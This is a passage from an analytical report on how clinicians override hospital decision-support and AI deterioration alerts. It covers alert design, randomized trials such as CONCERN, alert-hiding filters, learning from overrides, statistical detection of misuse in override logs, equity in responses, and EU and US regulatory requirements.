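| Design choice | Cause of overriding it addresses | How it can go wrong |
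|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The person alerted cannot act or lacks the relevant knowledge | The person who could act never hears of the alert |
| Threshold | Too many alerts are false | The system misses more patients |
| Timing | The alert arrives when the clinician is busy or has already decided | The response comes too late |
| Interruption | A pop-up breaks into other work | Nobody looks at a passive display |
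| Explanation | The clinician cannot check the alert against the patient | A wrong alert becomes more persuasive |
| Required reason | The clinician dismisses alerts by habit | The clinician picks the quickest reason |

A fall in the override rate does not show that any of these changes worked. For example, if 1,000 alerts have a PPV of 10%, and clinicians override 90% of the false alerts and 10% of the correct ones, they override 820 in total. If a redesign lowers the override rate for false alerts to 70% and leaves the rate for correct ones at 10%, the total falls to 640. All 180 of the additional alerts they accept are false, so the redesign has increased over-reliance without helping anyone. Trials that measure patient outcomes are therefore more informative.

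The most evidence of this kind concerns who receives the alert. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of warning tools, describes a randomized trial by Bailey and colleagues at one US hospital, with 19,116 patients from 2007 to 2011. The nurse manager received real-time alerts based on an early warning score. The alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, but patients flagged by the score died or went to intensive care as often in the alert group as in the control group. Raising the threshold to make alerts more accurate would probably not have solved this hospital's problem.

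*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested alerts sent to physicians in a randomized trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. A machine-learning model read each patient's electrocardiogram and flagged those at high risk of death. The trial met its primary outcome. Physicians can order tests or treatment immediately, while nurse managers have to persuade someone else, which may help explain why the result differed from that of Bailey's trial. However, the two trials used different models in different hospitals more than a decade apart, and neither directly compared alerts sent to different recipients.

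A third option is to alert a team whose job is to respond. Mayo Clinic nurses had to call a provider about high readings on Epic's Deterioration Index, and most saw no benefit in the score. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* reports that a deterioration index at RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey alerts rapid response teams when a patient reaches the highest risk category. Because this design combines a dedicated team with a tiered threshold, the study cannot show which mattered, or whether either caused the lower mortality.

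The same design can also work differently on different wards. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* includes a study in which Evans and colleagues tested a rule-based score that sent pager alerts on two wards of a US hospital in 2012 and 2013. Deaths fell on the ward with older, sicker patients but not on the other. The study compared deaths before and after the alerts were introduced, so other changes on the first ward could explain the fall.

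Researchers can measure the effect of showing an alert at all by generating alerts for a control group without delivering them. HospiMedica's *AI-Generated Real-Time Alerts for Declining Health Speeds Up Treatment* reports that a Mount Sinai study of 2,740 patients on four hospital units did this with machine-learning alerts about deterioration. Patients whose care teams received the alerts were 43% more likely to have their care escalated and significantly less likely to die. The study did not randomize patients, but its method would suit a randomized test of thresholds or timing well, because the undelivered alerts show what happens when clinicians receive no alert.

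About half of the Penn State trainees who criticized the sepsis alert said it appeared at the wrong moment, a complaint that changing an alert's timing addresses. Aviation researchers have tested "patient" alarms that wait while a pilot is busy, and Hussain and colleagues report some success with medication alerts that clinicians do not have to answer at a particular time. Only one study in their review let prescribers close an alert and reopen it later. Delaying an alert is more suitable for a drug that the patient will start tomorrow than for sepsis, where an hour's delay may matter.

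Explanations are meant to help clinicians check a risk score against the patient. In the simulation by Sivaraman and colleagues, explanations barely changed how often clinicians agreed with the advice. They could still have led clinicians to agree with more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice, but the simulation could not test this.

Requiring clinicians to give a reason for each override is meant to interrupt habitual dismissal, but it also adds work when the override is sensible. Clinicians also don't always give a reason when a system requests one. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes more than 4.4 million medication alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians overrode 95% of the alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%. There were 323 alerts for every 100 medications ordered for inpatients. At that volume, prescribers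 who had to give a reason would probably learn to choose whichever menu item is quickest to click.

### CONCERN, a score that nurses and physicians share

CONCERN is a machine-learning system that uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping to estimate a hospital patient's risk of deteriorating within 24 hours. Nurses who are worried about a patient check on them more often and write more notes than policy requires, sometimes before the patient's vital signs change. The system has no pop-ups or override buttons.

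Other staff can easily miss these signs. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, clinicians rarely view the comments in which nurses record their concerns. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* reports that nurses have trouble justifying a call for help when their concern rests on subtle changes. CONCERN uses the nurses' behavior to set a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, which every nurse, physician, nurse practitioner and physician assistant on the team can see. The software updates the icon hourly, and a double click opens the details behind the prediction.

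Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested the icon at four hospitals in two health systems in the northeastern United States and reported the results in a preprint, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. They randomly assigned 37 hospital units to show the icon and 37 to continue with usual care. The trial ran for a year in each health system, starting in October 2020 in one and October 2021 in the other, and included 60,893 hospital stays. The team had originally planned to introduce CONCERN in three phases, as described in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, but switched to randomizing units before the trial began, which allows a stronger comparison.

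| Outcome | CONCERN units | Usual care | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
| Average length of stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |

Cardiac arrests and readmissions within 30 days did not differ significantly. The preprint reports an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but its adjusted ratio and average stays both imply about 8.6%. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, which announced the trial's publication in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, repeats the main results for deaths, sepsis and transfers.

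The mortality result needs some care because the analysis counted only each patient's first event. If a patient went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there, the analysis recorded a transfer and no death. CONCERN units had more transfers, so some of their deaths may have gone uncounted. But even if every additional transferred patient had died, this would explain only about half of the difference in deaths, because CONCERN units had about 4 fewer deaths and about 2 more transfers per 1,000 stays.

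The trial also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort care order before any counted event. If red icons prompted conversations that led to such orders, the trial would have excluded some of the patients most likely to die from the CONCERN group. This is a realistic possibility, because hospitalists who agreed with mortality alerts in the study by Saleska and colleagues changed resuscitation orders more often. Comparing how many such orders followed the first yellow or red icon in each group would show how much these exclusions matter. Many of the researchers who tested CONCERN also helped develop it.

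With those reservations, CONCERN has stronger evidence of benefit than any design judged by its override rate. Transfers to intensive care rose but deaths fell, so the rise more likely means that some patients got there in time to benefit than that clinicians relied too heavily on the system. If the trial had measured only transfers, the rise would have looked like over-reliance.

The trial cannot show which of the model, the passive icon and the shared display helped, because usual-care units had no CONCERN score in any form. Rossetti and colleagues also do not report how often nurses and physicians looked at the icon or acted on it, and the icon has no answer button, so there are no overrides to count. A trial could test the shared display by showing the icon only to nurses in some units, only to physicians in others and to both in the rest.

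The design also creates a feedback loop, because a nurse who sees a yellow icon may check the patient more often, and the extra checks may raise the score. The physician would see what looks like growing concern, although the software prompted some of it.

### Hiding alerts that a physician will probably reject

Another approach is to predict who will dismiss alerts, without changing the alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, used alerts about combinations of diagnosis and drug at a teaching hospital in Taiwan from August 2018 to May 2019. After removing duplicates, they had 6,453 prescriptions with alerts. They trained several models to predict whether the physician would accept each alert, using the patient's sex, the diagnosis, the drug, the department and the physician's identity.

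The best model, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.94. It correctly identified 87% of the alerts that physicians accepted and 83% of those they rejected. The proposed system would show an alert only if the model predicted that that physician would accept it. Otherwise, the system would hide the alert or display it passively, and send the physician a weekly email listing all alerts.

The published figures imply that physicians accepted about 58% of alerts. Out of 1,000 alerts, the filter would therefore hide or soften about 425, including roughly 75 that the physician would have accepted. A bigger problem is that the model predicts physicians' responses, so even a perfectly accurate filter would hide correct alerts that physicians were going to dismiss.

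Suppose a group of residents receives 100 alerts about kidney function, 40 of them correct, and overrides 90% of them, at the same rate whether they are correct or false. The same residents also receive 100 allergy alerts and override 20, so their overall override rate is 55% (110 of 200). A filter trained on these responses stops showing them kidney alerts. They now see only the allergy alerts, and their override rate drops to 20%.

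The residents previously acted on four correct kidney alerts and now act on none, even though the filter is a success by the usual measure. They also have no chance to improve, because a resident who learns more about kidney dosing in the following month has no alert to accept. If senior physicians had accepted more of the kidney alerts, the filter would continue to show the alerts to them, although they needed them less than the residents did.

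A filter that hides alerts from clinicians who often override them carries a serious risk of hiding warnings they need. Slight and colleagues studied the heaviest overriders in a Boston network and found that about a third of their sampled overrides of drug interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 were inappropriate. In 34 of the 158 inappropriate overrides, the drug combination increased the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin in the nervous system, and in 26 it could have harmed the heart. The network had already screened its alerts to remove unimportant ones.

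Poly and colleagues had not yet put their filter into use, and they had no data on the physicians' age or experience. A physician's identity can partly substitute for both, but only if the physician has a history of alerts at that hospital, which a resident arriving on rotation lacks. The weekly email would preserve some information, but it could arrive after the patient had taken the drug for several days.

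A safer filter would predict whether an alert is correct. That requires checking a sample of alerts, including ones that physicians dismissed, against charts or outcomes. The hospital could also keep showing a random share of the alerts that the filter would hide, to detect changes in how clinicians respond. It could exempt the most dangerous drug combinations from the filter.

### Overrides as lessons for the AI

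In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose using overrides to change what clinical AI recommends. They base the idea on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's choices between possible answers. A physician who rejects a recommendation and prescribes something else makes a similar choice. The proposal covers recommendations for chronic diseases under contracts that pay for good patient outcomes. The authors work at a company called Altitude.

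Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons for an override, because each calls for a different correction:

- The clinician knows something about the patient that the system does not, so the system needs more data.
- The clinician has the same information but disagrees, so the system should reconsider its recommendation.
- The clinician agrees but lacks time or staff, so the system should learn nothing from the response.
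- A local protocol requires something else, so the system needs to know the protocol.
- The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation, so the clinician needs support.

In one example, a system recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug for heart failure. An experienced internist checks the patient's test results and accepts the recommendation. A nurse practitioner two years out of training knows that guidelines recommend the drug but has never started it alone, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts out of habit, as she does with 95% of recommendations. A system that counts each response equally gives too little weight to the internist's acceptance, wrongly counts the referral as disagreement, and gives too much weight to the third clinician's acceptance.

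To correct for this, the system estimates each clinician's capability, κ, in each area of medicine on a scale from 0 to 1. In simplified form, the probability that the clinician prefers their own action to the recommendation is:

P = σ(β × [value of own action − value of recommendation])

β = β₀ + β₁ × κ

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The values are the system's estimates of how good each action is for that patient under that contract. A higher κ gives a clinician's choices more weight, and β₀ is the weight everyone receives.

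The weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which a system stops making good but difficult recommendations because many clinicians cannot yet carry them out. In their example, 35 of 50 clinicians override a correct recommendation and have a κ of about 0.2. If the other 15 accept it and have a κ of 0.9, the weighting protects the recommendation only when capability counts for enough. With β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, the overrides have a total weight of 9.8 and the acceptances 13.7, so the system keeps the recommendation. With β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 0.5, the totals are 38.5 and 21.8, and the system learns to drop it.

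The method also depends on estimating clinicians' capability well. The system alternates between rating clinicians by how well its current values predict their choices and updating those values with the ratings as weights. A clinician who regularly notices something the system misses will be hard to predict and may receive a low rating. Singh and colleagues recognize that the process is circular and propose checking the finished model against patients' outcomes, then starting again if the actions it favors are associated with worse results. But sicker patients may receive different treatment and also do worse, so this check needs careful adjustment for differences between patients.

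Singh and colleagues identify two further problems that weighting does not solve. If the most capable clinicians share a bad habit, the system will learn it faster. And once the system stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept it, so no new response can show that dropping it was a mistake. The hidden kidney alerts had the same problem. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally bringing back some dropped recommendations and comparing the system with guidelines.

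The paper reports no test of the method on real data. Its ideas came from work on one live platform, and validation is under way. Its override rates for experienced internists (15%), mid-career nurse practitioners (55%) and early-career ones (80%) are illustrations, not findings. Many hospital alerts would also supply too little data for the method. The San Diego nurses each saw about eight COMPOSER alerts in five months, while Singh and colleagues expect a clinician in chronic care to respond to more than 10,000 recommendations in six months.

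### Tailoring by role, seniority or individual

Tailoring alerts by role is the easiest kind of tailoring to defend, because role determines what a person can do about an alert and designers don't have to judge whose overrides are better. A pharmacist can check a dose, a nurse can reassess a patient and a physician can change the treatment. San Diego's COMPOSER already has separate displays for nurses and physicians. The main risk is that no one handles an alert, for instance if alerts go to pharmacists but none is on duty at night.

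Seniority is a much weaker basis for tailoring alerts. Hospital records have not shown that senior physicians are reliably better at separating correct alerts from false ones, which would be a reason to show them fewer. In experiments, years of practice poorly predicted how well people used advice. In the Seoul emergency department, faculty overrode fewer drug alerts than residents, so a hospital that removed alerts from whoever overrode them most would take them from its trainees. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some junior doctors had seen colleagues miss doses or prescribe drugs to which patients were allergic when alerts went unheeded. The junior doctors wanted more relevant and more personalized alerts, which is different from showing fewer alerts to a whole grade of doctor.

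Tailoring alerts to each clinician would fit best in principle, since people in the same job vary widely, but hospitals rarely have enough data to do it safely. The Seoul faculty received about 17 alerts each in 18 months. If 7% were correct, as in the later study of similar alerts there, each physician saw about one correct alert, which is too few to show whether that physician wrongly dismisses correct alerts.

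Some personal adjustments carry less risk. *On the alert*, the report of a 2013 European workshop on medication alerts, suggested letting users change an alert's color or font size and called for research into whether this helps. It also proposed adapting alerts to the place of work. For example, a warning that two drugs together may cause too much sedation is useful in general practice but pointless in an operating theater, where the patient is under anesthetic. Turning that warning off in operating theaters would remove a false alert for a clinical reason, regardless of which clinician is on duty.

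Tailoring alerts to individual clinicians can also mean adding information while keeping the warnings. Under Singh and colleagues' proposal, the inexperienced nurse practitioner would still see the recommendation to start the heart failure drug, along with the patient's kidney function and potassium level, a starting dose and a date for the next blood test. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning clinicians to see the recommendation with or without the added information. If the information helps clinicians judge the advice, those who see it should accept more of the correct recommendations without accepting more of the wrong ones, and their patients should do better.

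## Using override records to detect misuse

A hospital could also search its override records for clinicians who follow alerts without checking, dismiss them unread or use them on the wrong patients. Each problem can leave a trace in the records, but ordinary work leaves similar traces.

### Traces in the log and their innocent explanations

| Problem | Possible trace | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
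| Over-reliance | Almost no overrides, and very short viewing times | Most alerts were correct, or the clinician had already reached the same conclusion |
| Disuse | Nearly every alert dismissed, whatever its content | Nearly all the alerts were false, or they repeated earlier ones |
| Workaround through meaningless reasons | The same reason every time, or "other" with no text | The reason was true each time, or the menu lacked the real one |
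| Workaround through altered documentation times | Measurements entered late or at times that avoid an alert | The nurse was looking after the patient and caught up on records later |
| Use by unintended staff | Responses from a role or department the alert was not meant for | The clinician was covering for a colleague, or the software alerted the wrong person |
| Use on unintended patients | Responses to alerts about excluded ages, wards or diagnoses | The patient had just changed wards, or the record listed an old diagnosis |

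A clinician who dismisses an alert very quickly seems not to have read it. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied a rule-based alert at a Singapore hospital campus that asked physicians whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. The 1,152 physicians in the study received 66,049 of these alerts between March 2017 and December 2018 and dismissed 91.2% of them. They dismissed 72.5% of all the alerts in under three seconds and 13.2% in under one second. Dismissal times were similar at every rank, from interns to attending physicians.

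The alert reappeared whenever a physician opened the patient's chart, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. It appeared an average of about 35 times per patient. A physician who had read the alert in the morning had little reason to read it again that afternoon, and some physicians who opened the chart may not have been responsible for the catheter. Physicians took an average of 5.9 seconds to respond to their first alert but 2.4 seconds to respond to their sixtieth, possibly out of habit or because they already knew the text.

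Wang and colleagues tried to measure habit directly. They gave each physician a habit score that started at zero and changed after every alert:

new score = old score + α × (latest response − old score)

The latest response counts as 1 for a dismissal and 0 for anything else, and α is a small number that sets how fast the score changes. Physicians with higher scores were more likely to dismiss the next alert. However, the score measures how consistently a physician dismisses alerts, not how much thought they give them. A physician who always dismissed the alert for a sound reason, such as leaving catheter decisions to another team, would also get a high score.

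Audit logs, which record every screen a user opens, can show what a clinician did after seeing an alert. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* traced 616 non-interruptive alerts that primary care physicians had opened. Physicians went straight to the patient's record after 55% of alerts that recommended a medication, but after 28% of those that only gave information. If a hospital treated every alert without a follow-up as ignored, most of those alerts would be messages that required no action.

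An override reason that prescribers give repeatedly can also look like a reflex when it is true. Cho and colleagues studied rule-based alerts about kidney function, using data from 2009 to 2011, and reviewed 250 overrides by physicians and nurse practitioners. The prescribers had given the same reason, "patient has tolerated this drug in the past", for 180 of them, and reviewers judged only 58 of those 180 overrides appropriate. However, about 200 of the 250 prescriptions were renewals, so the reason was probably often true, even where reviewers thought the patient's kidney function made the drug unsafe.

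Late documentation is harder to interpret. In the Black Book poll, about half of nurses said they had changed the timing of documentation or care to avoid negative flags. Many record systems store both the time of a measurement and the time someone entered it, so a hospital could check whether nurses take longer to enter readings that would trigger an alert. But abnormal readings come from sicker patients, who keep nurses busy, so nurses who aren't trying to avoid alerts could show the same delay.

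When the wrong staff appear to be using an alert, the cause is often a software fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt about patients' home medications that fired if a physician began the check before the pharmacist had finished. Another prompt, meant for hospital admissions, fired by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the record. A search for unintended users would list these clinicians, although they had only opened a chart or started a task early.

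The doctor named in the log may also be a junior who was only entering a senior colleague's order. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts*, from an English hospital, found that senior doctors who make prescribing decisions on ward rounds are often unaware of the alerts that follow. Cho and colleagues left five physician assistants out of their comparison of professions because it was unclear whether the supervising physicians had seen the alerts.

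### Deciding whether a high rate is unusual

Suppose clinicians at a hospital override 60% of alerts on average, and one clinician has overridden 16 of 20, or 80%. If that clinician's true rate is 60%, the standard error for 20 alerts is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20), or about 11 percentage points. The range within two standard errors of the average is 38% to 82%, so the clinician's rate could be due to chance. A colleague who has overridden 160 of 200 alerts also has a rate of 80%, but the standard error for 200 alerts is about 3.5 points, which puts the colleague's rate almost six standard errors above the average.

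A multilevel model pulls uncertain override rates towards the average. A simple way to do this is to add 20 imaginary alerts, 12 of them overridden, to each clinician's real ones. Statisticians call this a prior worth 20 alerts.

| Clinician | Observed rate | Calculation | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 overrides in 20 alerts | 80% | (12 + 16) ÷ (20 + 20) | 70% |
| 160 overrides in 200 alerts | 80% | (12 + 160) ÷ (20 + 200) | 78% |

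Even good statistical limits produce false alarms when a hospital checks many people. Among 300 ordinary clinicians who all have a true override rate of 60%, 95% limits will flag about 15 by chance. If the hospital repeats the check every month with new data, it will flag almost half of them at least once in a year.

Clinicians' true override rates differ. A prior worth 20 alerts amounts to assuming that these rates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of about 11 points. If each clinician received 200 alerts, more than half of them would fall outside limits that allow only for chance, and about nine in 300 would override 80% or more. The clinician with 160 overrides would be near the top of the normal range. Individual differences can be large. In Singapore, they accounted for about 72% of the variation in dismissals that the other factors in the model did not explain.

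Most clinicians also receive too few alerts for a hospital to judge their override rates. Of the 584 prescribers who triggered kidney alerts in the study by Cho and colleagues, 93% had 20 or fewer in three years. The remaining 40 triggered almost half of the alerts.

Cho and colleagues divided those 40 into the 25 who overrode the most, with an override rate of 95.0%, and the other 15, with a rate of 78.9%. Reviewers judged similar shares of the two groups' sampled overrides appropriate (28.4% and 31.6%), so there was no clear sign that the heavier overriders made worse decisions when they overrode an alert. But because they overrode more often, they made about 68 inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts, compared with about 54 in the other group. A hospital can use high override rates to help decide whose alerts to review, but it still has to review them to judge whether the overrides were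 appropriate.

### A clinician who overrides almost nothing

Suppose another clinician receives 200 alerts, of which 60 (30%) are correct and 140 are false, and overrides only four. Even if all four overridden alerts were false, the clinician accepted 136 false alerts. Unlike a high override rate, a rate this low establishes a minimum number of errors, as long as the 30% figure applies to that clinician's own alerts.

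Whether those 136 acceptances harmed anyone depends on what clinicians did next. If accepting a sepsis alert means starting antibiotics, up to 136 patients may have received drugs they did not need, but if it means rechecking the patient's temperature, each acceptance took only a few minutes. Some acceptances lead to no action. In the kidney disease trial described by Samal and colleagues, physicians signed only about a third of the blood tests they ordered from within the alert. A hospital therefore has to trace accepted alerts through to orders and treatments before it can call them harmful.

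Accepting nearly every alert may be the best policy. When alerts have a PPV of 30%, a clinician with no other information about the patient should act on every one if missing a correct alert is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as acting on a false one. That is plausible when the action is a quick examination, but much less so when it is a risky drug, so the same clinician could reasonably accept 98% of one kind of alert and 20% of another.

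### Stronger checks

A hospital can estimate how well clinicians separate correct alerts from false ones by reviewing samples of both accepted and overridden alerts, but it has to weight the results by how common each response is. Suppose a ward overrides 800 of 1,000 alerts and accepts the other 200. Reviewers examine 50 of each and find that 5 of the overridden alerts and 30 of the accepted ones were correct.

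| | Overridden | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts in the log | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct in the sample | 5 of 50 (10%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 35 of 100 |
| Estimated correct alerts | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The ward therefore dismissed an estimated 80 of its 200 correct alerts, or 40%. If reviewers simply combined the two samples, they would find only 5 of 35 correct alerts dismissed, or 14%, and badly underestimate the problem. The 40% estimate is still rough because reviewers checked only 50 overrides. The true share of correct alerts among all overrides could be anywhere from 3% to 22%, so the ward might have dismissed between about 18% and 59% of its correct alerts. A hospital could reduce this uncertainty for a whole ward by reviewing a few hundred charts, but it could rarely do so for each clinician.

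Reviewing accepted alerts can also reveal over-reliance that a review of overrides would miss. Park and colleagues counted repeat orders as overrides and found 27 genuine acceptances among their 382 rule-based drug alerts in Seoul (August 2019 to June 2020). Reviewers judged the physician's response right in 13 cases, wrong in eight and impossible to assess in six. In all eight wrong cases, the physician had followed an alert that was irrelevant to the patient.

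Reviewers should not know whose decisions they are judging. In the kidney study, Cho and colleagues hid each prescriber's override rate from the reviewers, who nevertheless knew that some prescribers were frequent overriders. The reviewers used detailed written criteria and agreed closely (kappa 0.93). Agreement was much lower in Seoul, where the log contained no reasons for overrides, so a clinician's result there could depend heavily on who reviewed the chart.

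Test cases with known answers avoid some of these problems. A hospital could show clinicians simulated patients in a training version of the records system, with equal numbers of correct and false alerts, and count how many of each they override. It should not plant false alerts in real patients' records, where someone might act on them. Clinicians who know they are being tested may read the alerts more carefully than they would during a night shift, so a good result would show that they can tell correct alerts from false ones, but not that they usually do. Small tests are also imprecise. If a clinician overrides four of 20 correct alerts, the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%.

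A model update can test, during ordinary work, whether clinicians respond to the content of alerts. Suppose an update raises PPV from 10% to 40%. Clinicians who dismiss 90% of false alerts and 10% of correct ones would see their override rate fall from 82% to 58%, without any change in how they judge alerts. Those who dismiss 90% of alerts regardless of content would stay at 90%. If an update instead made the model worse, clinicians who check alerts should override more, while those who accept every alert would not change.

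An update may also change the display, the threshold or which patients trigger alerts, and clinicians may need weeks to notice that accuracy has changed. Comparing wards that get the update early with wards that get it later would help separate the update's effects from those of other changes in the hospital.

Hospitals can also look for over-reliance by comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold. If the threshold is 60, patients with scores of 59 and 61 should be about equally ill, so a sharp rise in treatment at 60 would suggest that the alert is driving decisions. The comparison would also cover what clinicians do when no alert appears, which override records omit. However, hospitals would need patient outcomes to tell whether the patients above the threshold got too much treatment or those below it got too little.

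### Checking whether patients receive unequal care

A hospital can examine responses by patient group as well as by clinician. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, a study published in July 2026, examined responses in this way for 2.8 million guideline-based prompts about preventive care, chronic disease and related matters. The prompts went to 512 clinicians in primary care practices at one New York City health system during two separate years, ending in June 2019 and June 2022. Clinicians took a substantive action after 14.65% of them.

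Before adjustment for alert type, clinicians were about 2% less likely to act on an alert for a Black patient than for a White one. At the average rate of action, the gap was about a quarter of a percentage point. After adjustment, no racial or ethnic group differed significantly from White patients. The study describes this model as adjusting for the clinician too, but it only grouped the standard errors by clinician. That widens the margin of error without removing differences between clinicians, so the wider margin may partly explain why the gaps were no longer significant.

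The alerts themselves were distributed less evenly. Black patients were less than half as likely as White patients to trigger a medication alert rather than a preventive care alert (ratio 0.45), and about two and a half times as likely to trigger one about social needs such as housing or food. Women were 12 times as likely as men to trigger a screening alert. Some of these differences are appropriate, since guidelines recommend several cancer screenings only for women. Others could mean that the alert rules, or the records they use, miss patients who need care.

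Unequal exposure to different types of alerts can create a gap between patient groups in how often clinicians act on alerts, even when clinicians treat everyone alike. Suppose they act on 25% of medication alerts and 5% of social needs alerts for every patient. If 80% of one group's alerts concern medication and 20% concern social needs, clinicians will act on 21% of that group's alerts. If another group has the opposite mix, clinicians will act on only 9% of its alerts. Training clinicians to avoid bias would not close this gap, because the mix of alerts causes it.

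The researchers tried to measure how much of the inequality came from exposure, but some of their estimates are not credible. One odds ratio is about 18 followed by 27 zeros, which they acknowledge may be a sign of an unstable model. A smaller, more believable result is that clinicians were about 6% less likely to act for women than for men on the same type of alert. The researchers did not check whether the alerts were correct, so the study cannot show whether women missed care they needed or avoided unnecessary interventions. Over 60% of the alerts also had no record of how they were resolved, such as by an override or a cancellation.

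Override records alone would miss neglected patients who never triggered an alert. To check for misuse more fully, reviewers could start with patients who needed the recommended care and determine whether an alert appeared, whether someone acted on it and whether the patient received the care.

### What the law and accreditors require

None of the main rules and guidance in Europe or the United States clearly requires hospitals to measure override rates by user group. The EU AI Act comes closest because it requires human oversight and record-keeping for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output.

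Article 26 applies to organizations that use high-risk systems, including hospitals. They must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor how the system works. They must also keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace. A hospital could use override rates as part of this monitoring, but neither article requires this.

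These duties do not yet apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the EU has postponed the part of the Act that contains both articles. That part will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in Annex III and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which Cooley notes include medical devices. The later date would apply to most machine-learning alerts that count as medical devices. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, so the earlier date could apply to some triage tools.

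Some alerts may stay outside the rules for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), Annex III systems on the market before December 2027 must comply only if their developers substantially modify them afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably doesn't cover most of the drug alerts in the studies of residents and senior physicians.

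In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many AI tools as medical devices, and its monitoring work is at an early stage. In September 2025, it asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists human–AI interaction and the triggers for closer monitoring among the request's topics. Override rates would fit under either, but the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* states that it is for discussion only and sets no policy.

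Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the FDA plans to finalize guidance on managing AI devices throughout their working life, published as a draft in January 2025, during the fiscal year that began in October 2026. A separate FDA discussion paper from August 2026 covers monitoring of generative AI devices. That paper also sets no current expectations, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and the FDA is accepting comments on it until October 19, 2026.

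In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published voluntary guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The guidance names over-reliance as a risk and advises hospitals to monitor AI tools locally, most often those used to inform clinical decisions. It also recommends training for each role, confidential reporting of safety events to an independent body, and notice from vendors about updates that might call for an extra check. It does not mention override rates.

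The Joint Commission introduced a voluntary certification based on this work in June 2026. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists five areas that the certification covers, and one includes monitoring of "responsible use". This could include override rates, but they are not on the list. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certification.

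More general duties may still lead hospitals to examine overrides. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, argues that health systems have ethical and legal obligations to identify and manage risks to patients, and it warns of over-reliance on tools built on large language models. Black Book Market Research's *Healthcare AI Governance Readiness And Hidden Work Benchmark* recommends monthly reviews that include override rates, though its advice has no legal force.

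### Monitoring individuals or whole units

The case for monitoring individuals is that only a few people may have harmful habits. If a ward has 20 clinicians who each receive 200 alerts, and 19 of them override 60% while one accepts everything, the ward's override rate is 57%. Nobody looking only at that rate would notice a problem. The kidney alerts were also concentrated, with almost half coming from a small group of 40 prescribers, and Cho and colleagues suggested focusing efforts on them. A pharmacist could spend an hour with each one.

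Override records can be poor evidence of misuse because they leave out context. A log may name a resident who entered a senior physician's order, or a nurse whose alert had no button for "this is wrong". A manager who judges performance by override rate would blame both for something they did not control. In the Romanian survey, nurses with more alert fatigue and moral distress also intended to override more, so a nurse's high override rate could be a sign of an overloaded ward. Disciplining the nurse would then leave the cause in place and give other staff a reason to hide their overrides.

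Clinicians can also improve their figures without changing how they treat patients. If managers tell a team to cut its override rate from 80% to 60%, the team can accept another 20% of its alerts without following the advice. If managers set a minimum viewing time, clinicians can leave the alert open while they do something else. The log would then look better but be less useful for finding misuse. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* excluded practices with incentives to respond to alerts because some US health centers may already require particular response rates.

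Unit-level reporting avoids some of these problems. A ward collects enough alerts for a reliable override rate much sooner than one person does, and its staff have less reason to fear blame. Unit-level rates also point more directly to faults in the software. If every ward overrides the same alert 95% of the time, the hospital should examine the alert before the people who dismissed it. But small units offer little anonymity. If only one pharmacist works nights, a rate for night pharmacists identifies that person.

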